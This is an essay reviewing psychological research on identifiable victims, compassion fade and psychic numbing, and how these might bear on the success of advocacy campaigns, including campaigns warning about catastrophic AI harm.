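# Identifiable victims, psychic numbing and support for advocacy campaigns, including campaigns on advanced AI

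## The claim that visible victims win support for a cause

Transnational advocacy campaigns are efforts by private citizens in several countries to change what governments, companies or international bodies do. Some, such as the campaign against slavery, changed the law in much of the world, while others achieved little. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that the issue itself partly explains the difference. In their view, campaigners organise most effectively around two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially when a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to someone responsible. The other is legal equality of opportunity, as when a state refuses women the vote. Features of an issue that are supposed to predict a campaign's success are called *issue characteristics*.

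Many psychologists hold that people will do more for one person with a name and a face than for a larger number who appear only as a statistic, and that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows. Together with Keck and Sikkink's thesis, this suggests that campaigns about visible victims win because people feel more for victims they can see. Whether this explanation is right matters to anyone who campaigns about a disaster that has not happened yet, including those who warn that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people.

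### What Keck and Sikkink claimed

Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, quotes the book's thesis that "issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, and legal equality of opportunity" touch beliefs and experiences common to many cultures. In the same year as the book, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, restated the thesis as a claim about norms (shared standards of proper conduct) and referred to vulnerable or "innocent" groups rather than individuals. Neither version requires that anybody know the victims' names or that the victims be few (slavery had millions).

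In Keck and Sikkink's view, concern about bodily harm fits ideas of human dignity that most cultures share, even though they interpret such harm differently, so it suits campaigns that have to work in many countries at once. The innocence of the victims also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking and drinking gained force once people learned about secondhand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome, which injure people who never chose to smoke or drink. They also observe that much advocacy consists in holding particular actors personally responsible for the results of what they do. This is hard when the causal chain is long and involves many people.

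Campaigners for legal equality can attack a specific law, whose text makes the inequality plain even if nobody has been injured or photographed. The psychology of victims is therefore relevant to only half of the thesis.

Finnemore and Sikkink's best illustration compares the successful campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage with the campaign for temperance. The temperance campaign was similarly powerful and had many of the same organisers, but it never won over enough countries. Because the organisers overlap, the comparison is more informative than a list of successes. But temperance campaigners also spoke of beaten wives and hungry children, so their cause also involved bodily harm to vulnerable people, and a critic could fairly ask who decides which issues have the winning characteristics. Richard Price himself rejected such explanations altogether in earlier work on chemical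 weapons, arguing that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still permit.

### From campaigns to individual minds

The issue only partly determines whether a campaign succeeds. Price sorts the factors into characteristics of the activists, their targets and the issues, and much of the research he reviews concerns the targets. Campaigns do better where leaders care about their country's reputation and where organised groups inside the country take up the cause. Even a campaign with very sympathetic victims can fail if the government cares about neither its reputation nor those groups.

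The thesis explains why campaigns succeed or fail to achieve outcomes such as treaties and changed policies, whereas the psychological research explains how individuals respond, typically with a rating of sympathy or a small donation. Finnemore and Sikkink drew on experiments about conformity and self-esteem to explain why states follow norms, but warned that results for individuals are difficult to generalise to states. Their warning also applies to generalising from individuals to campaigns.

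A second, less obvious mismatch is that Keck and Sikkink's thesis concerns which *issue* a campaign takes up, whereas the psychology mostly concerns how someone *presents* an issue. A campaign against torture is about bodily harm whether it presents one prisoner's testimony or a table of four thousand cases. Campaigners tend to choose the testimony. The legal scholar Woods (2015) describes human rights advocacy as an appeal to moral intuitions that tries to make audiences feel something about the suffering of others, and notes that the earliest human rights campaigns told stories of individual suffering. This practice connects the two literatures, but it shows only what campaigners believe works, and they could be wrong.

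Twenty-three years after the book, Sikkink was still asking for a psychological foundation for its thesis, though readers might suppose it already had one. Price and Sikkink (2021), in *International Norms, Moral Psychology, and Neuroscience*, concede that scholars have yet to explain satisfactorily why some norms win out over others, and they urge their colleagues to learn from moral psychology.

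### Identified, single and few

An *identified victim* is a particular person who has already been harmed or is already in need, such as a child trapped in a well, and is usually shown with a name, a face or a story. A *statistical victim* is someone who will suffer harm according to a number or a probability, but whom nobody can identify yet, such as one of the forty people who will die at a dangerous road junction over the next ten years.

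The economist Thomas Schelling drew the contrast in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He argued that if a young girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, small donations will swamp the post office. But if the hospitals of Massachusetts will decay without a sales tax, and slightly more patients will die of preventable causes, hardly anyone will weep or write a cheque.

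Researchers have since named several distinct patterns in this area. The sums and death tolls in the examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim effect | Greater willingness to help an identified victim than statistical victims with the same need | A donor gives $20 to treat a named girl with malaria, but $10 to treat a child whom the clinic has yet to choose |
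| Singularity effect | Greater willingness to help one victim than a group with the same need | The donor gives $20 for the named girl, but $12 for her and seven named classmates together |
| Scope insensitivity | Concern or willingness to pay that rises little or not at all as the number of victims rises | A household would pay $30 to prevent 100 deaths and $31 to prevent 10,000 |
| Compassion fade | Compassion or helping that falls as the number of victims rises | A donor gives $20 for one child, $15 for five and $8 for fifty |
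| Psychic numbing | Loss of feeling in the face of mass death | A reader weeps over one earthquake victim's obituary and feels nothing at a toll of 80,000 |
| Proportion effect | Valuing lives saved by their share of the group at risk as well as by their number | A voter prefers a plan that saves 90 people out of 100 to one that saves 120 out of 10,000 |

*Psychic numbing* is the oldest of these terms in the field. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used it to describe people who had lived through mass death, and the psychologist Paul Slovic later applied it to how weakly distant audiences respond to large numbers of victims.

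Scope insensitivity and compassion fade are easy to confuse. A donor who is insensitive to scope gives $20 whether ten people are in danger or ten thousand, so a campaigner can state the true number without losing donations. If compassion fades, the donor gives less when ten thousand are in danger, and stating the true number reduces donations. Compassion fade is therefore the stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. It may also depend on the audience, since *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports it for environmental causes, but only among people who are not environmentalists.

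People's response to the numbers also depends on whether they see the options together. In *joint evaluation* they judge two or more options side by side, and in *separate evaluation* they judge one alone. A budget committee comparing the two plans in the table's last row can easily see that 120 is more than 90. Someone who reads about only one plan can't make that comparison, and "90 out of 100" sounds very good.

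The most harmful confusion, however, is between victims being identified, being single and being few. Political Violence at a Glance, a blog about research on conflict, cites Schelling's girl as an example of the "collapse of compassion", meaning that compassion declines as the number of people in need rises. But the girl differs from the hosp
ital patients in much more than number. We know who she is but not who they are. She will certainly die without the operation, while each patient faces a barely perceptible increase in risk. People can help her by posting some coins, but to help the patients they would have to accept a tax. Any of these differences could explain why the appeal for the girl succeeds and the appeal for the hospitals does not.

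The three properties do not always occur together. The passengers on the list of a lost airliner are identified, but there may be three hundred of them. If a clinic will fill one place on a life-saving treatment programme by lot next month, the person it will save is single but not yet identified. Three miners trapped underground are identified and few, but not single. If slightly dirtier air kills two extra people a year in a small town, those victims are few but statistical. A photograph of one face, however, makes its subject both identified and single. Facing History and Ourselves' *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* calls a single human face probably the most important image for representing a human life.

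An experiment that compares one named child with statistics about millions has the same defect, since its result cannot show whether donors responded to the child being identified or to there being only one. Campaigners could name three hundred victims as effectively as one if identification is what matters, but they should show only one victim if donors respond to a single person.

### Four steps from a victim to a victory

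To get from a victim's face to a successful campaign, four things have to be true:

1. An identified victim arouses more feeling than statistical victims do.
2. That feeling leads people to act at some cost to themselves, in money, time or votes.
3. What individuals do adds up to political pressure.
4. Campaigns with identified victims therefore succeed more often than campaigns without them.

Psychologists have several competing theories about why the first might hold. Even if it does, feeling can fail to win support, or can strengthen opposition. In *Awakening Activism*, a dissertation on the psychology of human rights campaigns, one study found that negative images, combined with a message about what people stood to gain, increased support for both personal and government action against hunger. Another found that emotions such as disgust tended to amplify people's existing views, which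 doesn't help with an audience that starts out hostile. People can also express support in a study without giving anything up.

Private action may not lead to political pressure. In Schelling's example, the girl gets her operation and the donors feel that they have done their part, but Massachusetts still has no sales tax. *Awakening Activism* reasonably argues that campaigns need mobilised individuals to supply their energy and material, but donating does not in itself make someone a mobilised citizen. Campaigns also don't always need many mobilised citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that domestic movements matter most while a norm is new. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow even without pressure at home, because their leaders want legitimacy and esteem. Some campaigners involve the public very little. Price highlights Matthew Evangelista's history of the scientists who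 pressed for arms control during the Cold War, largely through their expertise and access to leaders. They wanted to prevent a nuclear war, whose victims were all statistical.

Keck and Sikkink's thesis comes closest to the fourth step, which needs evidence about failed campaigns as well as successful ones, because bodily harm may be just as prominent in both. Price sees some merit in the complaint that scholars neglect failures, though he credits Keck and Sikkink with having considered some. Even a real difference in success rates could have a cause other than sympathy. Price reports, from Ann Marie Clark's study of Amnesty International, that new norms against extrajudicial killing emerged quickly because campaigners could attach them to human rights standards that states had already accepted. Perhaps campaigns against bodily harm win partly because so much law already forbids it. If so,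 the fourth step could be true for reasons that have little to do with the first three.

Catastrophic AI harm, meaning mass death, loss of human control or human extinction caused by advanced AI, fits this scheme badly. None of it has happened, so campaigners have no victim to name. Forecasters can give a probability that people will be harmed in the future, and in the case of extinction some of those people would never be born. The audience is also among the potential victims. A donor who reads about a sick child is usually safe from the child's illness, while someone who hears that AI might kill everyone has reason to fear for themselves, and fear may affect people quite differently from pity. The case meets only some of Keck and Sikkink's criteria. The bodily harm could hardly be greater, and its victims would include every kind of vulnerable person. But the chain of causes is long, experts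 dispute most of its links, and the people who would be responsible can reply that they have not hurt anyone in this way.

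## Theories of why one victim may move people more than many

In his 1968 essay for a volume on public spending, Thomas Schelling considered how much a government should pay to prevent a death. He thought the answer depended on whether anybody knew who was going to die. Suppose a guardrail will prevent about one death among the 10,000 people who use a mountain road. Each of them can decide how much to pay for a slightly smaller risk, much as they would when buying better tyres. If each would pay $100, the guardrail is worth $1 million to them as a group, and nobody has had to put a price on a particular person. Economists now call that sum the value of a statistical life.

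The method no longer works once a particular person is in danger. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote Schelling's view that such a death involves "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. According to Econlib, Schelling defended communities that spend millions on rescuing a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save a life every year. He argued that this isn't irrational, because accepting a small risk of a car accident is nothing like abandoning a known person in distress.

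Schelling did not say what about the known person matters, and nobody tested the possibilities separately for almost thirty years.

### Four differences between a known victim and a statistic

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and in the following months Americans gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, point out that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. They suggest four possible reasons why people respond so differently to the two cases.

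The most obvious explanation is vividness. Television showed the girl's picture, her tearful parents and the rescue as it happened, but nobody can film a child who will avoid measles next year. When Jenni and Loewenstein described their project to friends and colleagues, many of them proposed this explanation.

Another theory is based on certainty. A known victim will die unless somebody acts, while statistical deaths are only probable. People give extra weight to certain outcomes and tend to dislike a sure loss more than a gamble with the same average result. Most would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain. Ten certain deaths may therefore seem worse than a danger that kills ten people on average.

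Another theory is that people may be moved more when the victims make up a larger share of the reference group, meaning the people among whom the deaths occur. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly. After a plane carrying 120 people has crashed and killed everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120. On this view, a known victim is a reference group of one, and the whole group will die without help. The share can be anything from almost nobody to everybody, so there is no sharp line between identified and statistical victims.

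The last explanation is timing. People usually decide whether to protect statistical victims before anything has gone wrong, and whether to rescue a known victim afterwards. By then, they think about blame and responsibility, and find it harder to calculate costs and benefits.

Jenni and Loewenstein gave 127 students and shoppers pairs of short scenarios, each built to isolate one of these differences. In both versions of the pair about reference groups, a road safety programme would save exactly 25 lives a year. One version described them as 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads, and the other as all 25 who die at a single interchange. Some participants rated the scenarios one at a time, with other questions between the two in a pair. The rest saw each pair together and chose the more important one. A second study gave improved scenarios to 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, each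 of whom saw only one version.

| Difference | Rated one at a time: as predicted / opposite | Compared side by side: as predicted / opposite | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 / 13 | 4 / 1 | No significant difference |
| Certainty | 26 / 6 | 11 / 8 | No significant difference |
| Share of the reference group | 44 / 13 | 21 / 3 | Higher priority for a larger share (p < .06) |
| Judging after the event | 12 / 24 | 7 / 9 | No significant difference |

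The two middle columns count people, and everyone not counted there considered the two scenarios equally important. Only the share of the reference group had the predicted effect throughout, though in the second study the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Certainty mattered when people rated the scenarios one at a time but not when they could compare them, which suggests that, on reflection, they don't think it should matter. On timing, the raters leaned towards prevention, contrary to the prediction.

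Two tests did not support the idea that vivid details make people care more about a victim. For the airport study, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote a realistic news story about a man or woman trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake, and asked whether the authorities should close a nearby motorway to make the rescue safer. Some readers learned only the victim's sex, while others also read about the victim's job and family, and some of these also saw a photograph. Those who saw the photograph said they cared the least, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

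Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely an effect of the reference group's size, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They measured opinions about priorities, with no money at stake. They concede that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may simply look more effective than one that saves 25 out of 50,000, and that a more sympathetic victim than their secretary in a car accident might have produced an effect of vividness. Their test of timing varied whether the harm had begun: in one version a hiker had already reached a poisoned spring, and in the other he would reach it tomorrow. Both versions concerned one definite hiker, so the test could not show whether it matters that the victim is already a definite person.

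Loewenstein himself later doubted the conclusion. He and Deborah Small argued that people care more about "the victim" than about "a victim", whatever the size of the reference group. In their view, a victim becomes easier to imagine, and so to sympathise with, once chance or an official has determined who the victim is, even if the donor learns nothing else. They reported two experiments that supported this view.

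A defender of the reference-group theory could reply that an already identified victim has become a group of one. This reply is hard to refute, which is a weakness of the theory, because almost any danger has several possible reference groups. If a disease kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population, the same deaths can be counted as all of the susceptible group or as a tenth of the population. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore advise governments against using the size of the group to set policy, except perhaps where geography or a sensitive demographic trait defines it. Campaigners need not follow that advice, and can describe the same deaths as a tiny fraction of a country or as half of a village. Even so, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) still puts sensitivity to proportions first among the causes of the effect.

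### Feeling as a guide to value

Paul Slovic's explanation starts from affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad. He argues that people rely on affect because it is faster and easier than analysis, and that information has little influence on what they do if it arouses no affect. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes a process in which attention and mental images produce feeling, and feeling motivates help. A number supplies hardly any images, so it produces little feeling and little help. Slower, analytical thinking could correct this mistake, since most people agree on reflection that every life counts equally, but it tends to leave intuitive judgements uncorrected.

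Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead in a nuclear war. Szent-Györgyi said he could not multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million.

Imagery might explain why a face moves people more than a number, but not why one face moves them more than eight, since eight photographs contain more images than one. To explain that difference, Slovic draws on research by the psychologists David Hamilton and Steven Sherman, who found that people see an individual as a more coherent unit than a group. People think harder about an individual and form a clearer impression. Attention also spreads more thinly over a group, so each member may arouse less feeling.

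Slovic adds in *Valuing life* (2024) that people average their feelings about victims instead of summing them. Averaging alone would produce the same response to eight equally sick children as to one. To explain a weaker response to eight, the theory must also assume that people feel less about each child, either because their attention is divided or because a group makes a less coherent impression. If coherence matters, eight members of one family should lose less sympathy than eight strangers.

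### Holding feeling back, and giving up

On the affective account, large numbers never arouse much feeling. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposes that they could, but that people prevent it. Someone who expects the suffering of many to be overwhelming, or expects sympathy to lead to an expensive request, has a reason to hold feeling back. People might suppress the feeling after it begins, or prevent it so early that they never notice it.

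Some circumstantial evidence makes the hypothesis plausible. People predict that they will feel more about a larger disaster, though often they don't, and professional carers with heavier workloads report more compassion fatigue. Cameron and Payne counted 22 earlier studies in which compassion failed to grow with the number of victims, and 15 of them had asked for a donation, which gave people a motive for not caring. If the hypothesis is right, the difference between one victim and many should depend on whether people expect to be asked for money and on how well they can control their feelings. Neither should matter if groups simply fail to arouse emotion.

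If numbers arouse too little feeling, campaigners would do better with a more harrowing appeal. But if people are protecting themselves, such an appeal may give them more reason to do so, and campaigners would do better to ask for something small and manageable.

Another hypothesis is that people give less when their help seems futile. A donor may feel a great deal for a million hungry children and still keep her $10 because the problem would look the same afterwards. The $10 buys the same meals however many children are hungry, but it seems to achieve less when there are a million. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, attributes the proportion effect to this kind of judgement, in which helping a small share of those in need seems to achieve little. He attributes the identifiable victim effect to emotions such as sympathy and the guilt people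 expect to feel if they refuse.

Jenni and Loewenstein's theory concerns how bad a danger seems, and a disease that kills all 100 inhabitants of a village may seem terrible before anyone has proposed a cure. Futility, by contrast, can discourage people only when someone asks them to help. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the people who remain at risk.

Numbers may also move people less because they are hard to judge on their own. Most people have no idea whether six patients is a lot for a medical project to save, but they can judge a share against the whole. Research on consumer choices has found the same pattern. When people saw only one dictionary, they would pay more for a pristine one with 5,000 entries than for one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover, but they reversed their preference when they saw both. If this difficulty explains the effect, people who see two projects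 together should favour the one that saves more lives. Jenni and Loewenstein's side-by-side comparison can't settle this, because both road programmes saved 25 people, so participants could prefer the larger share without saving fewer people.

### Psychic numbing, from Hiroshima to the newspaper reader

In 1962 Robert Jay Lifton spent six months in Hiroshima interviewing 75 survivors of the atomic bomb. He concluded that many of them had stopped feeling while people died all around them, and that this had protected them by letting them half believe that no one was dying and avoid a sense of complete helplessness. Lifton noticed a milder version in himself. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within days the same horrors affected him much less, and he considered this distance necessary for his work.

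More than sixty years later, in a 2023 interview with Michigan Public, he still defined psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" and connected it with people who have been through severe trauma. The definition covers both people who can't feel and people who would rather not, the two possibilities that Cameron and Payne try to separate.

Lifton also extended the idea to people who had never been near the bomb. Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* reproduces a passage in which he claims that Hiroshima contaminated "the American mind" as well as its Japanese victims, because Americans needed to avoid feeling morally culpable. This version already involves distance, but it also includes a motive for not feeling.

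Slovic extended the term "psychic numbing" further, to citizens who read about a genocide in another country and do nothing. He cites Lifton on the rescue workers of Hiroshima, who had to turn off their feelings to function, and in his 2024 paper he compares them with hospital staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. Numbness allowed the rescue workers to go on helping amid unbearable suffering, but it leads to apathy in readers who have seen only a number.

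Slovic kept Lifton's term "psychic numbing" but proposed a different cause. He argued that the feeling never arises in the reader. Interviews with survivors can't test that account, so the evidence has to come from experiments on distant audiences. Cameron and Payne's hypothesis is in some ways closer to Lifton's original idea, because in both, people shut out feeling to protect themselves.

Slovic has used "psychic numbing" for two different patterns. In 2007 he used it to mean that feeling declines as the number of victims grows. In 2024 he called that decline "compassion fade" and used "psychic numbing" to mean that feeling still increases with the number of victims, but more and more slowly.

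### Four curves for the value of saving lives

Slovic draws these patterns as curves relating the number of lives saved, N, to the value people place on saving them, V. Two curves show how people might reasonably value lives. If all lives count equally, V rises in proportion to N. If large losses also threaten a community's survival, V should rise more steeply as N grows. Slovic added in 2024 that the last members of a group or species would be especially valuable.

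The other two curves describe how people actually respond. In one, each further life adds less than the one before. Slovic borrows this shape from research on the senses, which found that a small change is easy to notice in a faint light or a quiet sound and hard to notice in a bright light or a loud sound. The psychologist S. S. Stevens described this pattern with a power function, in which perceived strength equals physical strength raised to an exponent, usually below one. With an exponent of 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright. In the other curve, V is highest for a single life, starts to fall at two and eventually collapses.

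Slovic describes the shapes of curves for how people value saving lives but gives no formulas, so the exponents in this example are only illustrative. Saving one life has a value of 1 here.

| Curve | Illustrative formula | 1 life | 100 lives | 1,000,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | V = N | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Steeper for large losses | V = N^1.2 | 1 | 251 | about 15.8 million |
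| Diminishing | V = N^0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Collapsing | V = N^−0.25 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

On the diminishing curve, if one life alone has a value of 1, one more life on top of 100 adds about 0.05, and one more on top of a million adds about 0.0005. A life therefore adds less value when many others are in danger, but a million lives together are still worth a thousand times as much as one. A public that followed this curve would badly undervalue a catastrophe but would still care far more about it than about a child in a well.

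The diminishing curve also can't explain why a donor would give less to eight children than to one, because on that curve eight children are worth 2.8 times as much as one. Slovic recognised that the curve was inadequate. Diminishing sensitivity implies a strong response to the first deaths that continues as the toll rises, and he saw no such response to genocide in Rwanda or Darfur. He therefore proposed the collapsing curve, though tentatively and based partly on an experiment his own group had not yet published. Taken literally, the collapsing curve would mean that people prefer saving one person to saving that person and 99 others. Hardly anyone would choose that when comparing the two options directly, so the curve makes sense only as a description of what people feel when they consider each case on its own.

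Evidence for one of these shapes often supports another theory too. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people thought a treatment had to save many more lives to deserve the same grant when the disease had more potential victims. Slovic counts this as support for the diminishing curve, but anyone who cares about the share of patients saved would answer the same way.

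### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, and *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats that as likely. An experiment can tell them apart only where they predict different results.

| Theory | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Vividness | More detail about a victim increases help even if the number of victims, the certainty of harm and the share at risk stay the same |
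| Certainty | Ten sure deaths matter more than a danger that kills ten on average, though nobody knows in either case who will die |
| Share of the reference group | The same number of deaths seems worse in a small group than in a large one, even before anyone proposes a remedy |
| A victim already determined | Help increases once somebody has settled who the victim is, even if donors learn nothing about that person |
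| Feeling as a guide to value | Making people calculate beforehand reduces help for a known victim but hardly affects help for statistical ones |
| Coherence | Eight members of a family arouse more feeling than eight strangers |
| Suppressed feeling | Feeling for many victims drops when people expect a costly request, and drops most in those who control their emotions well |
| Futility | Donors give less to the same child after hearing of others they cannot help, even if they feel no less for the child |
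| Numbers that are hard to judge | People favour the project that saves more lives as soon as they see the options side by side |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Eight victims receive more than one victim does, but less than eight times as much |

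## Experiments comparing identified with statistical victims

The easiest of these predictions to isolate is that people give more once a specific victim has been determined. Small and Loewenstein tested this with a game. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then held a draw in which half of them lost all of it. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost. In some sessions, the student drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give. In others, the student decided before drawing. The number revealed nothing about the person, and the players never learned each other's identities.

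Students who had already drawn a number to determine the victim gave $3.42 on average, while those who had yet to draw one gave $2.12. Almost the same proportion of each group gave nothing (15% and 19%), so determining the victim beforehand affected how much people gave but not whether they gave.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea with a real charity. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for filling in a survey and received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses with needy families. The letter described four families on the waiting list, including a single mother of four whose home had a leaky roof and birds in the attic. Half of the people read that Habitat had already chosen which family would get the next house, and half read that it would choose later. Neither group was told which family it was. When Habitat had already chosen, people gave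 an average of $2.93 and 70% gave something. When it had not, they gave an average of $2.33 and 57% gave something.

Small and Loewenstein checked whether donors might have had less faith in a charity that had not yet chosen a family. They showed the letters to another 42 students, a small sample, who thought both versions about equally likely to lead to a house and the families about equally needy.

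Psychologists often express such gaps in standard deviations, which measure how much gifts vary from person to person. Gifts in both experiments had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so the $1.30 gap in the game is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the 60-cent gap in the Habitat experiment is about a quarter of one. If one student were picked at random from each version of the game, the one who had already drawn a number would be more generous about two times in three. For the Habitat letters, the figure would be about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

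Neither result is very secure. Even if the wording of the Habitat letter made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about one time in twenty. In the game, the experimenters assigned each session as a whole to one version, so a single unusually generous session could have shifted the average.

### Rokia and the statistics

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic used appeals closer to those of real charities. They paid people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter about hunger in Africa and an envelope for any donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other gave statistics, such as more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia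 who needed food immediately.

The researchers also tested whether people would treat the two appeals more equally if they understood the bias. In the first of four studies, half of the participants read a short lesson beforehand. It explained that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and gave the girl in the Texas well as an example. In the third study, some participants saw Rokia's story and the statistics together. In the fourth, some participants did arithmetic before reading the letter, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute, while the others described their feelings on hearing words such as "baby".

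| Study | Before or alongside the letter | Average gift after the statistics | Average gift after Rokia's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | Nothing | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| 1 | Lesson about the bias | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| 3 (159 people) | Nothing | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| 3 | Story and statistics together | – | $1.43 |
| 4 (165 people) | Arithmetic | $1.54 | $1.19 |
| 4 | Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |

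People who were shown only Rokia gave at least twice as much as people who were shown statistics about millions of victims. Teaching people about this bias removed the difference, but only because they gave less to Rokia. They gave practically no more to the millions, so the charity received less overall.

Participants might have read the lesson as a hint that they ought to give Rokia less. The second study, with 99 people, tested this by telling half that people react "more" to specific victims and half that people react "less" to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the four groups, and the wording made no significant difference. But everyone in that study had read some version of the lesson, so it could not replicate the finding that the lesson reduced gifts.

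The fourth study fits Slovic's theory that feeling guides giving, since doing arithmetic first reduced gifts to Rokia and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged. But every group did a task before reading the letter, so the questions about feelings might have raised gifts to Rokia, rather than the arithmetic lowering them. That seems less likely, because people in the first and third studies gave her similar amounts without answering those questions.

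Participants' reported feelings fit the theory less well. Across the first study, including the people who had read the lesson, gifts averaged $2.12 after Rokia's story and $1.21 after the statistics. Yet those who read about Rokia did not report being significantly more upset, sympathetic or touched. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic point out that feelings and gifts were most strongly correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). With about thirty people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

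The letters also differed in more than identification. Rokia's letter promised that "any money that you donate will go to Rokia" and that it would change her life. The other letter listed disasters in four countries without explaining what $5 could do about any of them. A donor who wanted to see a result would have had good reason to prefer Rokia, even if they didn't care whether the victim was identified. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic recognised that a gift to help millions might seem too small to matter, and they designed the fourth study partly to avoid this problem. That study shows that calculation can reduce gifts to Rokia, but not which features of her letter attracted gifts.

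### One child or eight, with or without names

To separate the effect of identification from the effect of number, researchers have to vary both. Kogut and Ritov (2005) did this in *The identified victim effect*, using a story about sick children whose lives depended on a very expensive new drug. Participants read about either one child or eight. In each group, some participants were given names, ages and faces, while others were given no identifying details. The researchers showed the eight identified children in a group portrait and used one face from it for the single identified child.

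In their second study, just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem said how much they would give. Adding a name and a face increased the amount when there was one child, but had essentially no effect when there were eight. Participants also reported the most distress over the single identified child. Neither identification nor the number of children had a reliable effect on its own, but their interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in what people offered, a lot for such a small change to a story. Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern with real money in a third study.

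If this is right, campaigners gain little by naming victims unless they show only one.

### Pooling the results

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 results in a meta-analysis, which averages effects across studies and gives larger studies more weight. They found that identification increased helping, with an average correlation of 0.05. A correlation of 0 would mean that the appeal someone read didn't predict how much they helped, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it predicted this exactly. At 0.05, the appeal accounts for 0.25% of the variation in helping. In an experiment with gifts as varied as those to Habitat, that would be a difference of about 20 cents.

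Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly with single victims, with photographed children in poverty who bore little responsibility for their need, and with requests for money. These conditions describe Rokia almost exactly, so a defender can argue that the average is low because researchers have tested the effect in unsuitable settings. But conditions picked out after the fact deserve caution, because dividing 41 results by enough features will make some groups look better than others by luck.

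The largest studies had already given reason to doubt the effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, note that the three studies with the most statistical power in the meta-analysis found effects of almost zero. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. Publication bias would produce this pattern, because researchers would publish small studies that happened to find a large effect and leave the disappointing ones unpublished.

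Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that allows for publication bias. It fits many statistical models, some assuming a real effect and some assuming that positive results are more likely to be published, and gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. The corrected correlation was 0.002, which for gifts like those to Habitat is a difference of less than one cent.

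The reanalysis also produced a Bayes factor of about 15 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data are about fifteen times as probable if identification has no effect as if it has one. A reader who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 94% confident that there is no effect. The evidence for publication bias was only moderate, though, and an average across very different experiments can be close to zero even if a few kinds of appeal work well. Finding out whether Rokia's appeal works therefore required repeating the experiment.

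### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues ran a new version of the experiments on Rokia, the statistics and the lesson about the bias, and found no preference for Rokia. The appeal people read accounted for 0.0% of the variation in what they offered to give, and the data were compatible with at most 0.3%, compared with 6% in the first of the original studies. Without that preference, the experiment could not test whether the lesson reduces it. However, these participants only imagined donating, while those in the original studies had five one-dollar bills in their hands.

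Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with the original portrait. In 2019 they recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had registered in advance. That left around 230 people per group, compared with about 30 in the original. Participants read that the drug would cost $500,000 whether there was one child or eight, and imagined they had just earned $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. They then rated their distress, their sympathy and how responsible they felt for helping.

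Giving a name and a face made no detectable difference to gifts, distress or sympathy, and neither did the number of children or the combination of the two that had mattered in Jerusalem. The average offer was about $3 in every group. The study had enough participants that it would very probably have detected an effect one-sixth the size of the original.

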